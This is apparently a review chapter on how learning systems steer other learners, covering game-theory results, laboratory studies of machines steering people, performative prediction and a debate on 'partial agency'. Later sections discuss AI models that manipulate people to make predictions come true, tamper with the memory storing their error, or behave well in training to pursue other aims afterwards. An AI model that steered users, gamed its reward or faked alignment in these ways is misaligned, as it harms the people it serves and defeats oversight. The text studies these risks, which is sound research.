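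### What a leader has to know

The leader in the three-action game knew the learner's payoffs, but finding the best plan can be hard even for a leader that also knows the exact learning rule. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) proved in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence of moves against a mean-based learner, even if the leader can mix its actions. This result is about approaching the best plan in the hardest games. The seller in Braverman and colleagues' auction has a simple, near-perfect plan, so computational difficulty doesn't protect that buyer.

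Not knowing the learner's payoffs is a greater obstacle. In *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) constructed two games with the same payoffs for the leader but different payoffs for the learner. Whatever the leader does, some no-regret learner will keep the leader's average payoff below its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount in one of the two games. This holds even if the leader knows it is playing one of these two games, because the learner's behaviour may not reveal which.

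Zhang and colleagues then asked what extra knowledge would be enough. The leader needs a reasonable estimate of how the learner will respond to each of its mixtures, and it can get one if it knows something about how the learner updates. Suppose both players have two actions and the learner always shifts towards the action that would have given it a higher payoff in the last round. The leader can then see from the direction of each shift which action the learner prefers against the mixture just played. It repeatedly halves the range of mixtures to close in on the point at which the learner switches, then commits to a mixture slightly to the side where the learner responds as the leader wants. In a second case, the leader knows the learner's update formula and step sizes. It plays each of its own actions in turn and infers the payoffs from how the learner's probabilities change, even if the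 learner adds random noise to hide them.

The memory that makes mean-based learners exploitable also makes their payoffs slow to learn. To see how such a learner responds to a new mixture, the leader must play that mixture long enough to outweigh all its earlier play, so each test can take several times longer than the last. Brown and colleagues constructed games in which the number of rounds needed to find the Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with the number of the leader's actions against one mean-based learner. In the same games, it grows only polynomially against any learner without swap regret, even though no leader can exploit such a learner.

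A leader can avoid the long tests by changing its average play a little at a time and watching how the response changes. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang (2025) showed in *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* that this method finds a strategy that no small change would improve much, although a very different strategy may be better. The time needed grows moderately with the size of the game but exponentially with the precision the leader wants, and they proved that the exponential growth is unavoidable.

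The leader's task is even harder if the follower's payoffs change at random from round to round. In *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types*, Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) proved that a leader that starts without knowing the follower's possible payoffs, and sees only the follower's responses, can't guarantee that its own payoff will approach that of the best commitment. It can if it also learns the follower's payoffs after each round.

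In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the leader a simulator that predicts the learner's next move from the history of play. In a large set of games, a good enough simulator cuts the number of interactions needed to find a near-Stackelberg strategy from exponential to polynomial, even counting interactions with the simulator. But when the leader has a forecast of the learner's payoffs that may be wrong, no strategy can in general guarantee both nearly the Stackelberg value if the forecast is accurate and no regret if it is wrong.

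## A machine that steers people in a laboratory game

A leader that doesn't know a follower's payoffs can vary its own play and watch how the follower responds. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested this on people in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*.

The researchers recruited participants online and paid each of them a flat $2 for 10 to 14 minutes. Participants moved a cursor left or right to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar's height showed the participant's cost, which depended on the cursor's position and on a number that a machine chose. Participants never saw that number. The machine had its own cost and a rule for learning to lower it. Three experiments, each with 20 different people, used the same screen and costs and differed only in the machine's learning rule.

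If $h$ is the cursor's position, from −1 to 1, and $m$ is the machine's action, the costs are

$$c_H = \tfrac12 h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac13 hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}, \qquad c_M = \tfrac12 m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

A cost is a payoff with the sign reversed, so each side does better when its number is lower. The person's cost is zero at $h = 0.1$, $m = 0.7$, and the machine's is zero when both actions are 0. Four other outcomes matter, and the formulas give these costs:

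| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side responds to a correct model of the other | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Chasnov and colleagues chose the coefficients to spread these outcomes across the screen, so the cursor's position would show which one a person had reached.

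### The slower side leads

In the first experiment, the machine followed the gradient of its own cost, updating 60 times a second:

$$m \leftarrow m - \alpha\,(m - h).$$

For any cursor position $h$, the machine's cost is lowest when $m = h$, so each update moves $m$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $h$. The researchers tested seven values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, each in two 40-second trials, in random order. At $\alpha = 0$ the machine stayed at −0.2, its part of the Nash equilibrium. At $\alpha = 1$ it copied the cursor instantly. The program mirrored the controls at random, which kept participants from memorizing a good position.

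People settled near −0.2, the Nash equilibrium, against the unmoving machine. They moved to the right as the rate rose, and settled near 0.2, the equilibrium where the person is the Stackelberg leader, against the instant copier. At each extreme, the average position did not differ significantly from the predicted equilibrium but clearly differed from the other one.

The likely reason is that people learn by nudging the cursor and watching the bar. A machine with a rate of 0.003 closes only about a sixth of the gap in one second, so the bar mostly shows the direct effect of the nudge. At a rate of 0.1 the machine closes more than 99 percent of the gap, so the bar also shows the effect of the machine's response, which is the effect through the follower in the leader's gradient. At the Nash equilibrium the direct effect is zero, but when the machine follows, moving right lowers the person's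 cost at a rate of 0.32 per unit. A person can follow that slope to 0.2 without knowing there is another player.

As in Fiez and colleagues' theory, the side that adapts more slowly leads. When the machine adapts faster, the person's cost falls from 0.144 to 0.080 and the machine's cost stays the same. Chasnov and colleagues point out that two players who each follow their own plain gradient would stop at the same place however fast either adapted. The change in outcome is therefore evidence that people were not naive learners in this game.

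A more detailed cost display can push people back towards naive play. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated this experiment with 30 people per version, some of whom controlled the cursor in two dimensions. Most saw only their current cost, shown as the size of a circle. One group instead saw a grid of 49 shaded dots around the cursor, each showing what the cost would be at that point if the machine's action stayed the same. Faster machines still moved people from near the Nash equilibrium towards the Stackelberg one, but people with the dots stayed closer to Nash. At an intermediate adaptation rate, people with the dots had higher costs than they did against a slower machine, which did not happen with the circle.

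The dots accurately showed what would happen if the player moved and the machine didn't, which is the prediction a naive learner uses. But in this game, acting on that prediction leads to the worse equilibrium. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the dots when the machine was slow, because the dots' predictions then came true.

### A correct model that backfires

In the second experiment, the machine estimated how the person responded to it. Trials of 20 seconds came in pairs. In one, the machine played along a line, $m = Lh$. In the other, it played along the same line shifted by a constant. It then took the median actions from both trials and divided the change in the person's action by the change in its own:

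$$L_H = \frac{h' - h}{m' - m}.$$

This is the slope of the person's policy, or how far the person moves for each unit that the machine adds. The machine next computed the line that would minimize its own cost if that slope stayed the same,

$$L \leftarrow \frac{1 - 2L_H}{1 - L_H},$$

and repeated the process ten times.

The machine starts by copying the cursor, with $L = 1$. A person who responds optimally then has a slope of −0.2, moving 0.2 to the left for each unit the machine adds. At the starting point, the machine's cost falls when the person moves left, so it raises $L$ to 1.17. But the person's cost is lowest when the machine's action is high, near 0.7, and a steeper line yields more of that action for each step to the right. The person therefore moves right, the opposite of the response used to calculate the update. If the person keeps responding optimally, $L$ rises to 1.26, then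 1.30, and approaches 1.35. The person's cost falls to 0.060, and the machine's more than doubles.

Game theorists call this end point a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. Each side has a correct belief about how the other responds, and its policy is the best one given that belief. By the end of the experiment, the slopes of both policies were not statistically distinguishable from the predicted slopes. The actions moved towards their predicted values but fell somewhat short.

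The machine lost even though it estimated the person's slope accurately in every round. It treated the person's policy as fixed when choosing its own, although the person's policy depended on that choice. A naive learner makes the same assumption about its opponent's actions.

### Committing to a reaction

In the third experiment, the machine no longer modelled the person. It again played two 20-second trials at a time, with slightly different slopes, $L$ and $L + \Delta$. It compared its own costs, $c$ and $c'$, and moved the slope in the direction that had cost it less:

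$$L \leftarrow L - 2\,\frac{c' - c}{\Delta}.$$

Suppose the machine starts by copying the cursor (a slope of 1) and also tries a slope of 1.1. An ideal person moves from 0.200 to 0.228, and the machine's cost rises from 0.020 to 0.026, so the machine lowers the slope to about 0.88. Further steps take the slope towards 5/11, or about 0.45, where the person's best position, the machine's action and the machine's cost are all 0.

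This outcome is a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The leader commits to a rule that sets its action based on the follower's, rather than to a single action, and the follower picks the best point the rule allows. Here, committing to a rule helps the machine much more than committing to a single action would. If the machine could commit only to a single number, its best choice would be −0.08. The person would respond with −0.16, and the machine's cost would be 0.016, slightly below the 0.020 of the Nash equilibrium.

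The next table gives the person's cost at three cursor positions under three rules that the machine might use.

| Person's action | Machine always plays 0 | Machine copies the person | Machine plays 5/11 of the person's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.089 | 0.144 | 0.112 |
| 0 | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.096 |
| 0.2 | 0.143 | 0.080 | 0.112 |

The middle row is the same under all three rules because the machine plays 0 whenever the person does. The rules differ in how the person's cost changes when they move away from 0. The person gains by moving left if the machine always plays 0, and by moving right if it copies them. Under the 5/11 rule, moving either way makes the bar grow, so the person stays at 0, where the machine's cost is lowest.

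Starting from 0, a small move to the right directly raises the person's bar by 0.133 per unit, and each unit that the machine adds lowers it by 0.293. The two effects cancel if the machine adds 0.133/0.293, or 5/11, of a unit for every unit the person moves, which gives the slope. No rule could have moved anyone if the bar had depended on the cursor alone. Press and Dyson's extorter has the same kind of influence in a repeated game, since it also commits to a way of reacting.

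After ten rounds, people's positions and the machine's costs were no longer significantly different from the machine's optimum. This is weak evidence of an exact match, because the p-values were 0.06 and 0.07, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and 20 people are too few to rule out a small remaining gap. The slope was still measurably different from 5/11. This is partly expected, because even with ideal responses the rule only reaches about 0.47 by the tenth round.

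Chasnov and colleagues describe the result as optimizing the machine's cost at the human's expense. That is right compared with the start of the experiment, since the person's cost at the predicted equilibria rises from 0.080 to 0.096. But 0.096 is still well below the 0.144 that people incurred against a machine that never adapted, so whether the steering harmed them depends on which machine they would otherwise have faced.

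The result held in several variations. The machine also reached its optimum when it started from a slope of 0 instead of 1. With 18 more participants, the researchers moved the machine's optimum to different points on a small grid, and the same rule led people to each of them. They also repeated all three experiments with cost functions of a different form, and play again moved to the predicted equilibria.

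### Steered by responding well

In each experiment, people did roughly what a perfect cost-minimizer would have done given the machine's rule, so the machine could steer them without relying on confusion or bias. It needed only the cursor's position and its own cost to reach its optimum, and it never estimated what people wanted.

Other machines do estimate a person's aims. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, a robot helped 20 people with wrist movements and inferred their cost functions as they moved. For a typical participant, the estimate settled within about 20 seconds. So leaving out this estimation was a design choice, and it makes the method easier to use with people whose preferences are unknown.

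These people were not exploitable in Hartline's technical sense, because the machine earned only its Stackelberg value, the same amount it would have earned against a perfectly rational follower. This value includes reaction rules among the policies the machine could commit to.

A less responsive person would have done better. Suppose a participant had found the spot at 0.2 at the start and kept the cursor there, whatever the machine did. With the cursor fixed, the machine's cost is lowest when it copies, so its learning rule would have kept it at $L = 1$, and the person's cost would have stayed at 0.080 instead of rising to 0.096. By the formulas, ignoring a test slope of 1.1 would have added only about 0.0003 to the participant's cost. The machine learned how to steer people because they promptly adjusted to each small test.

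To hold out like this, a person has to suspect that the bar is responding to them for a reason, and little on the screen suggested that it was. Participants rated the task as undemanding. Those who left comments after the third experiment did not mention another player, and one wrote that the task was easy and "just required focus". Chasnov and colleagues note that a person could in principle reason about the machine's choice of policy, that the machine could then reason one level higher, and so on without end, but they saw no sign of this in practice.

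### An adversary that practised on simulated people

A shaper can't restart a real person, but it can train against a model of people instead. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that this can work.

In the simplest task, a participant repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a happy or sad face, depending on whether the choice had earned a reward. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would carry a reward, aiming to get the participant to choose a target square as often as possible. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the whole task, so it could not place rewards only on the target.

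The researchers first trained a neural network to predict people's choices, using records of 484 people who had done the task without this program. They then froze the network and trained the program against it by reinforcement learning. When the program interacted with real people, the network received each person's choices and rewards, and the program used the network's internal state as a running summary of what that person had learned so far.

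On average, 157 new participants chose the target 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated people the program trained on had chosen it 76.4 percent of the time, so most of the program's skill carried over to real people. When the program trained instead on the choices of a standard learning algorithm, it got that algorithm to choose the target a similar 73.4 percent of the time.

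The program put rewards on the target when the participant was likely to choose it, and used the other square's rewards when the participant was unlikely to choose that one, so most of them went unseen. In simulations against the standard algorithm, a few early rewards were enough to keep the chance of choosing the target at 70 to 80 percent. The program then used up the other square's rewards near the end, while rewarding the target more often to cancel their effect.

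This is opponent shaping in the full sense, since the program planned around how the person would learn. Chasnov and colleagues' machine needed no model of how people learn, because people adapted to each rule within a single trial. The harm is also harder to find here, because anyone who chose the same square every time would have collected 25 rewards whichever square it was. The program therefore changed people's choices without making the target the worse option.

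Dezfouli and colleagues also applied the method to a task about holding back a response and to a social exchange game. In the exchange game, they trained another version whose goal was a fair outcome. CSIRO (2021), the Australian research agency where Dezfouli worked, says the method can be used to build trust. As with ShapeLLM, the effect on the other party depended on the shaper's goal.

### People who push back

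People sometimes refuse to be steered even when refusing costs them money. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 first-year biology students at two German universities play 60 rounds for money against one of four computer programs. The students were not told whether their opponent was a person. Against all four programs, a student would earn the most by always cooperating.

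| Program | Students | What it enforces, on average | Program's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | Student gains a third as much as the program above mutual defection | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion | 14 | Student gains two-thirds as much | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | Student falls two-thirds as far as the program below mutual cooperation | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | Student falls a third as far | €0.237 |

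The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played. The reported totals work out to about €0.13 a round for a student facing strong extortion and about €0.28 for one facing strong generosity. But the extortionate programs earned less than the generous ones, because students cooperated with them in only 34.2 percent of rounds, compared with 67.7 percent with generous programs.

Unlike Press and Dyson's simulated learners, students facing extorters did not learn to cooperate with practice. Between the first ten rounds and the last ten, cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 to 76 percent. Cooperation with the extorters rose from 30.3 to 39.7 percent, which could be chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extorters never cooperated, compared with one in 30 of those facing generous programs.

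Hilbe and colleagues interpret the students' lower cooperation with extortionate programs as punishment. Against strong extortion, cooperating 10 percent less often cost a student €0.011 a round and cost the program €0.029. More than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

Plain reciprocity could produce much of the same pattern without anyone noticing the extortion. Students were almost four times as likely to cooperate after the other side had cooperated. The incentives were similar across the programs, but the extorters always opened with defection and never cooperated after mutual defection. A student who copied the other side's last move would soon be locked into defecting. The generous programs opened with cooperation and sometimes offered it again after mutual defection, which gave such a student a way back.

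Later experiments qualify the idea that extortion fails against people. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, found that extortionate strategies can do better than generous ones. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people attempt extortion when they play each other, but succeed only in games where extortionate policies are part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the attempts break down cooperation. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, players who behaved like extorters earned more than their partners, but they earned less than generous players until the researchers added a €10 bonus. The extorters' partners often defected in response, even though this reduced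 their own earnings, and the extorters did not become more cooperative.

### Beyond one slider and an assigned cost

The students in Hilbe and colleagues' study could see the other player's moves and played for real money. Participants in Chasnov and colleagues' study saw only a bar and earned $2 however they played, so they had no partner to resent and little reason to resist. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that visibility explains their different results, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that the bar game is close to the best case for a machine that steers people.

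The followers in this game were also unusually easy to learn from. The researchers told people what to minimize and showed them their cost at every moment, and people settled within 20 seconds, so each trial produced a clean measurement. Someone using a recommendation feed or a budgeting app has several aims, some of them unsettled, and may not learn for months whether a choice was good. A machine steering that person would have to run each test for much longer, and its measurements would mix the person's response with the effects of everything else that had changed.

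Scale is another obstacle. With one action on each side, a proportional rule has a single slope to adjust. If the person and the machine each controlled ten things, the rule would have 100 slopes. Testing them one at a time would take 101 trials for a single update, or about 34 minutes at 20 seconds per trial. More efficient sampling could shorten this, and a company with millions of users could run the tests in parallel, although a rule tuned to the average user would fit many individuals badly. Isa and colleagues simulated a game with 64 human and 128 machine actions, but an algorithm stood in for the person, and only the machine's speed varied. They list the limited controls and visible costs among the limitations of their experiments.

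The same principle should apply wherever people adjust to a system whose behaviour affects them. Whoever sets the system's reactions can change which choice is best for those people while leaving them free to choose. Chasnov and colleagues' variations suggest that this does not depend on one special formula, but how strong the effect would be outside the laboratory is an open question.

Someone with a record of the system's behaviour may be able to detect steering that the person being steered cannot. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues study adversaries that control the delivery of rewards, as Dezfouli and colleagues' program did. They model the person with a neural network of only four hidden units, whose workings they can map, and use it to build a method for auditing reward schedules for covert steering. They say no practical tool could do this before.

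## Predictors that change what they predict

Chasnov and colleagues' machine influenced people by acting on a number they cared about. A system that only makes forecasts can also influence people, because they read the forecasts and act on them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this defeats economic forecasting, since any forecast with enough authority and reach will change the activity it describes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call this effect performativity, meaning a prediction's causal influence on its own target. The influence can make a prediction more or less accurate. A video service that expects a visitor to like a clip displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a clear road attracts drivers who then fill it.

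Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954, as did Herbert Simon in separate work on election forecasts. Suppose both forecast and outcome lie between 0 and 1, and let $R(\hat y)$ be the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast $\hat y$. The forecast comes true if $\hat y = R(\hat y)$. The outcome cannot be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if $R$ is continuous, at least one forecast must come true when published.

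More than one prediction about the same event may be self-fulfilling. If depositors trust a forecaster enough, a prediction that a bank will fail can come true because they withdraw their money, and a prediction that it will survive can come true because they don't. Accuracy alone gives the forecaster no reason to prefer either prediction.

### Stable and optimal predictors

Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name performative prediction. In their framework, deploying a model changes the data that the model then meets. Their simplest example is a biased coin, which can stand for whether a viewer watches a recommended film. Let $x$ be $+1$ for viewers with some known trait and $-1$ for everyone else. A viewer watches with probability

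$$\tfrac12 + mx + ktx,$$

and the model predicts $\tfrac12 + tx$. Here $m$ is the trait's own effect, $k$ measures how strongly people move towards the prediction, and $t$ is the one number that training can adjust.

Suppose the current data come from people who saw the predictions of a model with setting $s$. A model with setting $t$ then has an average squared error of

$$L(t,s) = \tfrac14 - 2t(m+ks) + t^2.$$

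A designer who takes the data as given picks the best $t$ for the current $s$, which is $t = m + ks$. The process settles when the new setting equals the old one, at $t = m/(1-k)$. This model is performatively stable, meaning that it is the best predictor of the world its own predictions have produced. A designer who knows that $s$ will follow $t$ minimizes $L(t,t)$ and gets the performatively optimal model, $t = m/(1-2k)$. With $m = 0.1$ and $k = 0.3$, the results are as follows.

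| Model | $t$ | Prediction for $x=+1$ | Viewers with $x=+1$ who watch | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone saw a prediction | 0.1 | 60% | 63% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its predicted odds are wrong. Its exaggeration adds 0.0056 to the error, but it also moves people further from fifty-fifty. People who are closer to certain to watch, or not to watch, are easier to predict, which reduces the error by 0.0102.

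The stable and optimal models are the Nash and Stackelberg solutions from the first section. The stable model is a best response to a population that it treats as fixed, while the optimal model leads the population and anticipates its response. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the improvement from stable to optimal into learning, which means fitting current conditions better, and steering, which means moving people to where prediction is easier. Going from the stable setting to the optimal one raises the error on current data by 0.0115, but steering lowers the error by 0.0161, so the whole improvement comes from steering.

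The difference grows quickly as the influence gets stronger. At $k = 0.6$ the stable model predicts 75 percent for one group and 25 percent for the other, which exactly matches the actual rates. The optimal model predicts 100 and 0, and is right for about 90 percent of people. If people move away from predictions, so that $k$ is negative, the optimal model understates the difference between the groups. The loss function does not measure whether the viewers are better off. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field's aim as producing models that do well on the distribution they induce, and the optimal model meets that aim better than the stable one.

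A designer can easily check for stability by collecting data while the model is running, refitting, and seeing whether the new model is any better. Optimality is harder to check because, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, a designer generally can't tell from data gathered under one model how any other would do once deployed. To find the optimum, a company would have to try different models on people and compare the results, as Chasnov and colleagues' machine did with its slopes.

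### Retraining until nothing changes

Companies commonly deal with shifting data by retraining. In the coin example, retraining from $t = 0$ gives 0.1, 0.13, 0.139 and 0.142, approaching the stable model and reducing the remaining gap to 0.3 of its size each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Let $\epsilon$ measure how far the data move when the model changes, $\gamma$ measure how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and $\beta$ measure how much the loss gradient changes when the data do. If $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the gap by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the coin example, that ratio is the size of $k$.

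Stronger reactions can keep retraining from settling. If drivers overreact to a traffic forecast, with $k = -1.2$, the same retraining gives 0.1, −0.02, 0.124, −0.049 and 0.159, and the swings widen until the probability reaches 0 or 1. Earlier work showed that common algorithms still settle, in a randomized sense, when the influence is strong. But each deployment gives people new predictions to react to, and according to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), the number of models these algorithms must deploy grows polynomially with the desired precision.

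A stable model can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing a person hears challenges what they already believe. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might happen in radiology. Junior doctors learn to read scans from an AI system's annotations, senior doctors lose skills they no longer practise, and the system learns from the doctors' confirmations of its suggestions. The records would then show that the system and the doctors agree closely, even when both are wrong.

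*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence the data. It also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Morgenstern was therefore too pessimistic about whether accurate forecasts are possible, but accuracy alone does not make a forecast desirable.

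### What different training methods reward

Whether a predictor is stable or optimal depends on how its designers train it. Treutlein and Hudson analyze this in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* for an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Their oracle gives the probability of an event that its answer may affect.

Supervised learning adjusts a model to reduce its error on examples paired with the right answers. In the coin example, the training program waits for each viewer's choice and moves the prediction a little towards it. The program treats the choice as fixed, although the prediction helped to cause it. The adjustments average out to zero where $t = m + kt$, which is the stable setting of 0.143.

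A designer could instead treat the prediction as an action and its accuracy as a reward, as in reinforcement learning. The program would try various values of $t$, measure the accuracy of each after people had reacted, and favour the best, eventually arriving at the optimal 0.25. Both programs use the same measure of error on the same people, but only the second is rewarded for reducing that error by changing what people do.

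Treutlein and Hudson proved that, under a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, the stable predictions are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game between two parts of an oracle. One part reports a probability, and the other updates its belief about the event based on the report. Gradient training that leaves out the second part's reaction is naive learning in this game.

They consider oracles with this kind of stop-gradient safer than ones without. Such an oracle reports what it believes and doesn't choose among self-fulfilling predictions to improve its score. Which self-fulfilling prediction it reaches depends on where training starts and how the search proceeds, so it could still settle on the forecast that ruins the bank. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that the safest oracles would predict only things they can't influence.

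### The parts that pay and the parts that profit

Even under supervised training, a large network could in principle learn to reduce its errors by influencing the world. Demski argues in *Partial Agency* that the training works against this. Suppose a network answers a series of questions, and a slightly worse answer to the first would change the world so that the second became much easier. Giving the worse answer would then reduce the network's errors over the whole series.

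Gradient descent, however, adjusts the network one answer at a time. After the first question, it weakens the parts of the network that made that answer worse. After the second, it strengthens the parts that produced the correct easy answer, which need not be the parts that made the question easy. If some of them are the same, the manipulation may survive for a while, but other parts that can also give the easy answer will be strengthened too, without having been weakened after the first question. Demski likens these other parts to parasites. They grow, the manipulative parts shrink, and eventually the network stops using its first answer to make the second question easier. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, explicitly tracks whether an action helped later.

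Treutlein and Hudson's analysis of prediction markets offers a way to put numbers on this. In their model, each trader submits a forecast and gets a score for its accuracy, and the published forecast is a weighted average of them all. A trader who exaggerates pays the full price in accuracy, but moves the published forecast only a little, and everyone benefits when the outcome becomes easier to predict. If $n$ equal traders forecast the coin, each scored by squared error, their equilibrium is

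$$t = \frac{m}{1-k-k/n}.$$

| Traders | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium $t$ | 0.250 | 0.182 | 0.149 | 0.143 |

A single trader steers the outcome as much as the optimal model does. Ten traders come close to the stable forecast, even though each is a full agent that accounts for its own influence. This is only an analogy for a network, whose parts are not traders, but it shows how steering can disappear when everyone shares the gain and only the trader who steers bears the cost.

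Demski concludes that learning processes produce partial agents by default, because learning requires a situation to recur with feedback each time, and effects that carry over from one occasion to the next tend to get lost. Demski doesn't claim that every learning method works this way, and leaves open whether the argument can be made formal.

### Objections

Commenters on the post raised several objections to the argument. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, agreed that gradient descent would not teach a model to tamper with future questions, but thought it might teach one to tamper with the present one. Training could produce a network that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, such as a low number in the part of the computer's memory that stores the error. The network would give good answers until it understood the machine well enough to produce an output that exploited a software flaw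 and overwrote the number. The benefit and the drawback of tampering would then fall on the same answer, so the parasites could not displace the network.

Another commenter thought this unlikely because training tends to instil goals that are simple to express in terms of a model's inputs, just as evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a concern for spreading their DNA. Dai replied that with varied enough data and enough computation, the simple goals would score worse than the one that refers to the memory. Demski agreed with Dai's original point and accepted that a model that ignores later consequences might still do more than fit its beliefs to the world. This is a substantial concession because the parasite argument covers influence that carries over from one example to another, so someone worried about the current example needs a different safeguard.

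Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued that training could select a full agent that looks like a partial one, either because it discounts the future or because it behaves well during training to pursue other aims afterwards. Hubinger added that training may favour simple networks, and that full agents might be simpler to describe because it is odd for an agent to ignore some channels of influence. Demski agreed that strategic manipulators might be common among the networks that training initially favours, but argued that they would lose in the long run if training penalized manipulation. This gives little assurance in practice, because everyone stops training early.

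Demski's post also contains a reservation that strengthens Hubinger's case. If a network develops a single planning component (in market terms, one trader that holds all the weight), all the gradients pass through it, and parasites have too little information to exploit its plans.

AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained partial agency differently. Learning algorithms usually assume that each piece of data is an independent draw from the same source. For example, an algorithm that learns from separate records of games can't represent its opponent changing policy between games, so it treats a repeated game as a one-off. On this account, partial agency is a limitation of the learning algorithm, and a capable enough model could get around it. If the model is trying to maximize some simple function of the world's history, it can follow the same reasoning Shah did and start using the channels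 of influence that the learning algorithm neglected.

Demski replied that the independence assumption was irrelevant. His example was Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and doesn't assume independence. It adjusts its confidence in each hypothesis according to how well it predicted, regardless of how much it influenced the published forecast. A hypothesis that gives up accuracy to make the world more predictable therefore loses out to one that predicts the results without giving up any. As for models that reason their way out, Demski claimed only that training can favour partial agency while "the rules of the game remain intact". Shah agreed with that limited claim but expected any such restriction to handicap powerful systems too much, or to fail if they worked by planning internally.

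This disagreement is mostly about what a trained model is. We can infer a good deal about a model's behavior from Demski's argument if the model is a set of habits shaped by training. If it instead has a goal and can reason about how to achieve it, the incentives during training matter less than which goal it ended up with.

Another objection concerned evolutionary algorithms, which copy and vary whole networks and keep the ones that do best. These algorithms don't divide credit among a network's parts, so a setting that does worse now but much better later could survive. Demski doubted that the effect would last, since later mutations could remove the behaviour. Demski also pointed out that evolutionary methods need a task that can be restarted or simulated, which lets the designer optimize from outside the environment. The commenter later marked the argument as apparently incorrect and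 credited Demski with the correction.

Demski's follow-up, *The Credit Assignment Problem*, traces the dispute to the difference between offline and online learning. In offline learning, one can run a complete strategy, add up its results and compare it with others. An agent learning online gets a stream of rewards and doesn't know which of its actions caused them. Prediction is easier because the outcome shows which way the forecast should have moved. Evolution selects whole organisms without a model of what caused their success, so Demski treats it as a counterexample to the view that learning to act always requires a model. But evolution seems short-sighted, since it can favour a gene that helps its carriers relative to others while harming the population.

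### How an outer loop restores the incentive

Algorithms that select among whole learners are common in machine learning, and they can bring back the influence that gradient descent ignores. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this directly in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They call the influence auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. They don't consider it inherently bad. A driver-assistance system that predicts a collision and warns the driver makes its own prediction false, as its designers intend. But a hospital model might rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If doctors then relaxed their care because of the model, patients could die.

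Krueger and colleagues distinguish between having an incentive and responding to it. A recommender that gets credit for predicting clicks always has an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict. If its training never connects a recommendation with later changes in who visits, the incentive stays hidden, and the recommender does not respond to it. A change in the training method may cause it to respond, even if the measure of success stays the same.

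The researchers built two small tests. In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero if the learner ignores its effect on later rounds. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will have no randomness in the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the first number's entire variance from the next round's error, so it lowers the total error whenever that variance is above 0.25.

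In the second test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round and costs 1 in the next, so an agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the agent's discount factor to zero, so it should care only about the current reward. A designer wants the agent to defect here, because defection shows that it is not giving up current reward to improve its future circumstances.

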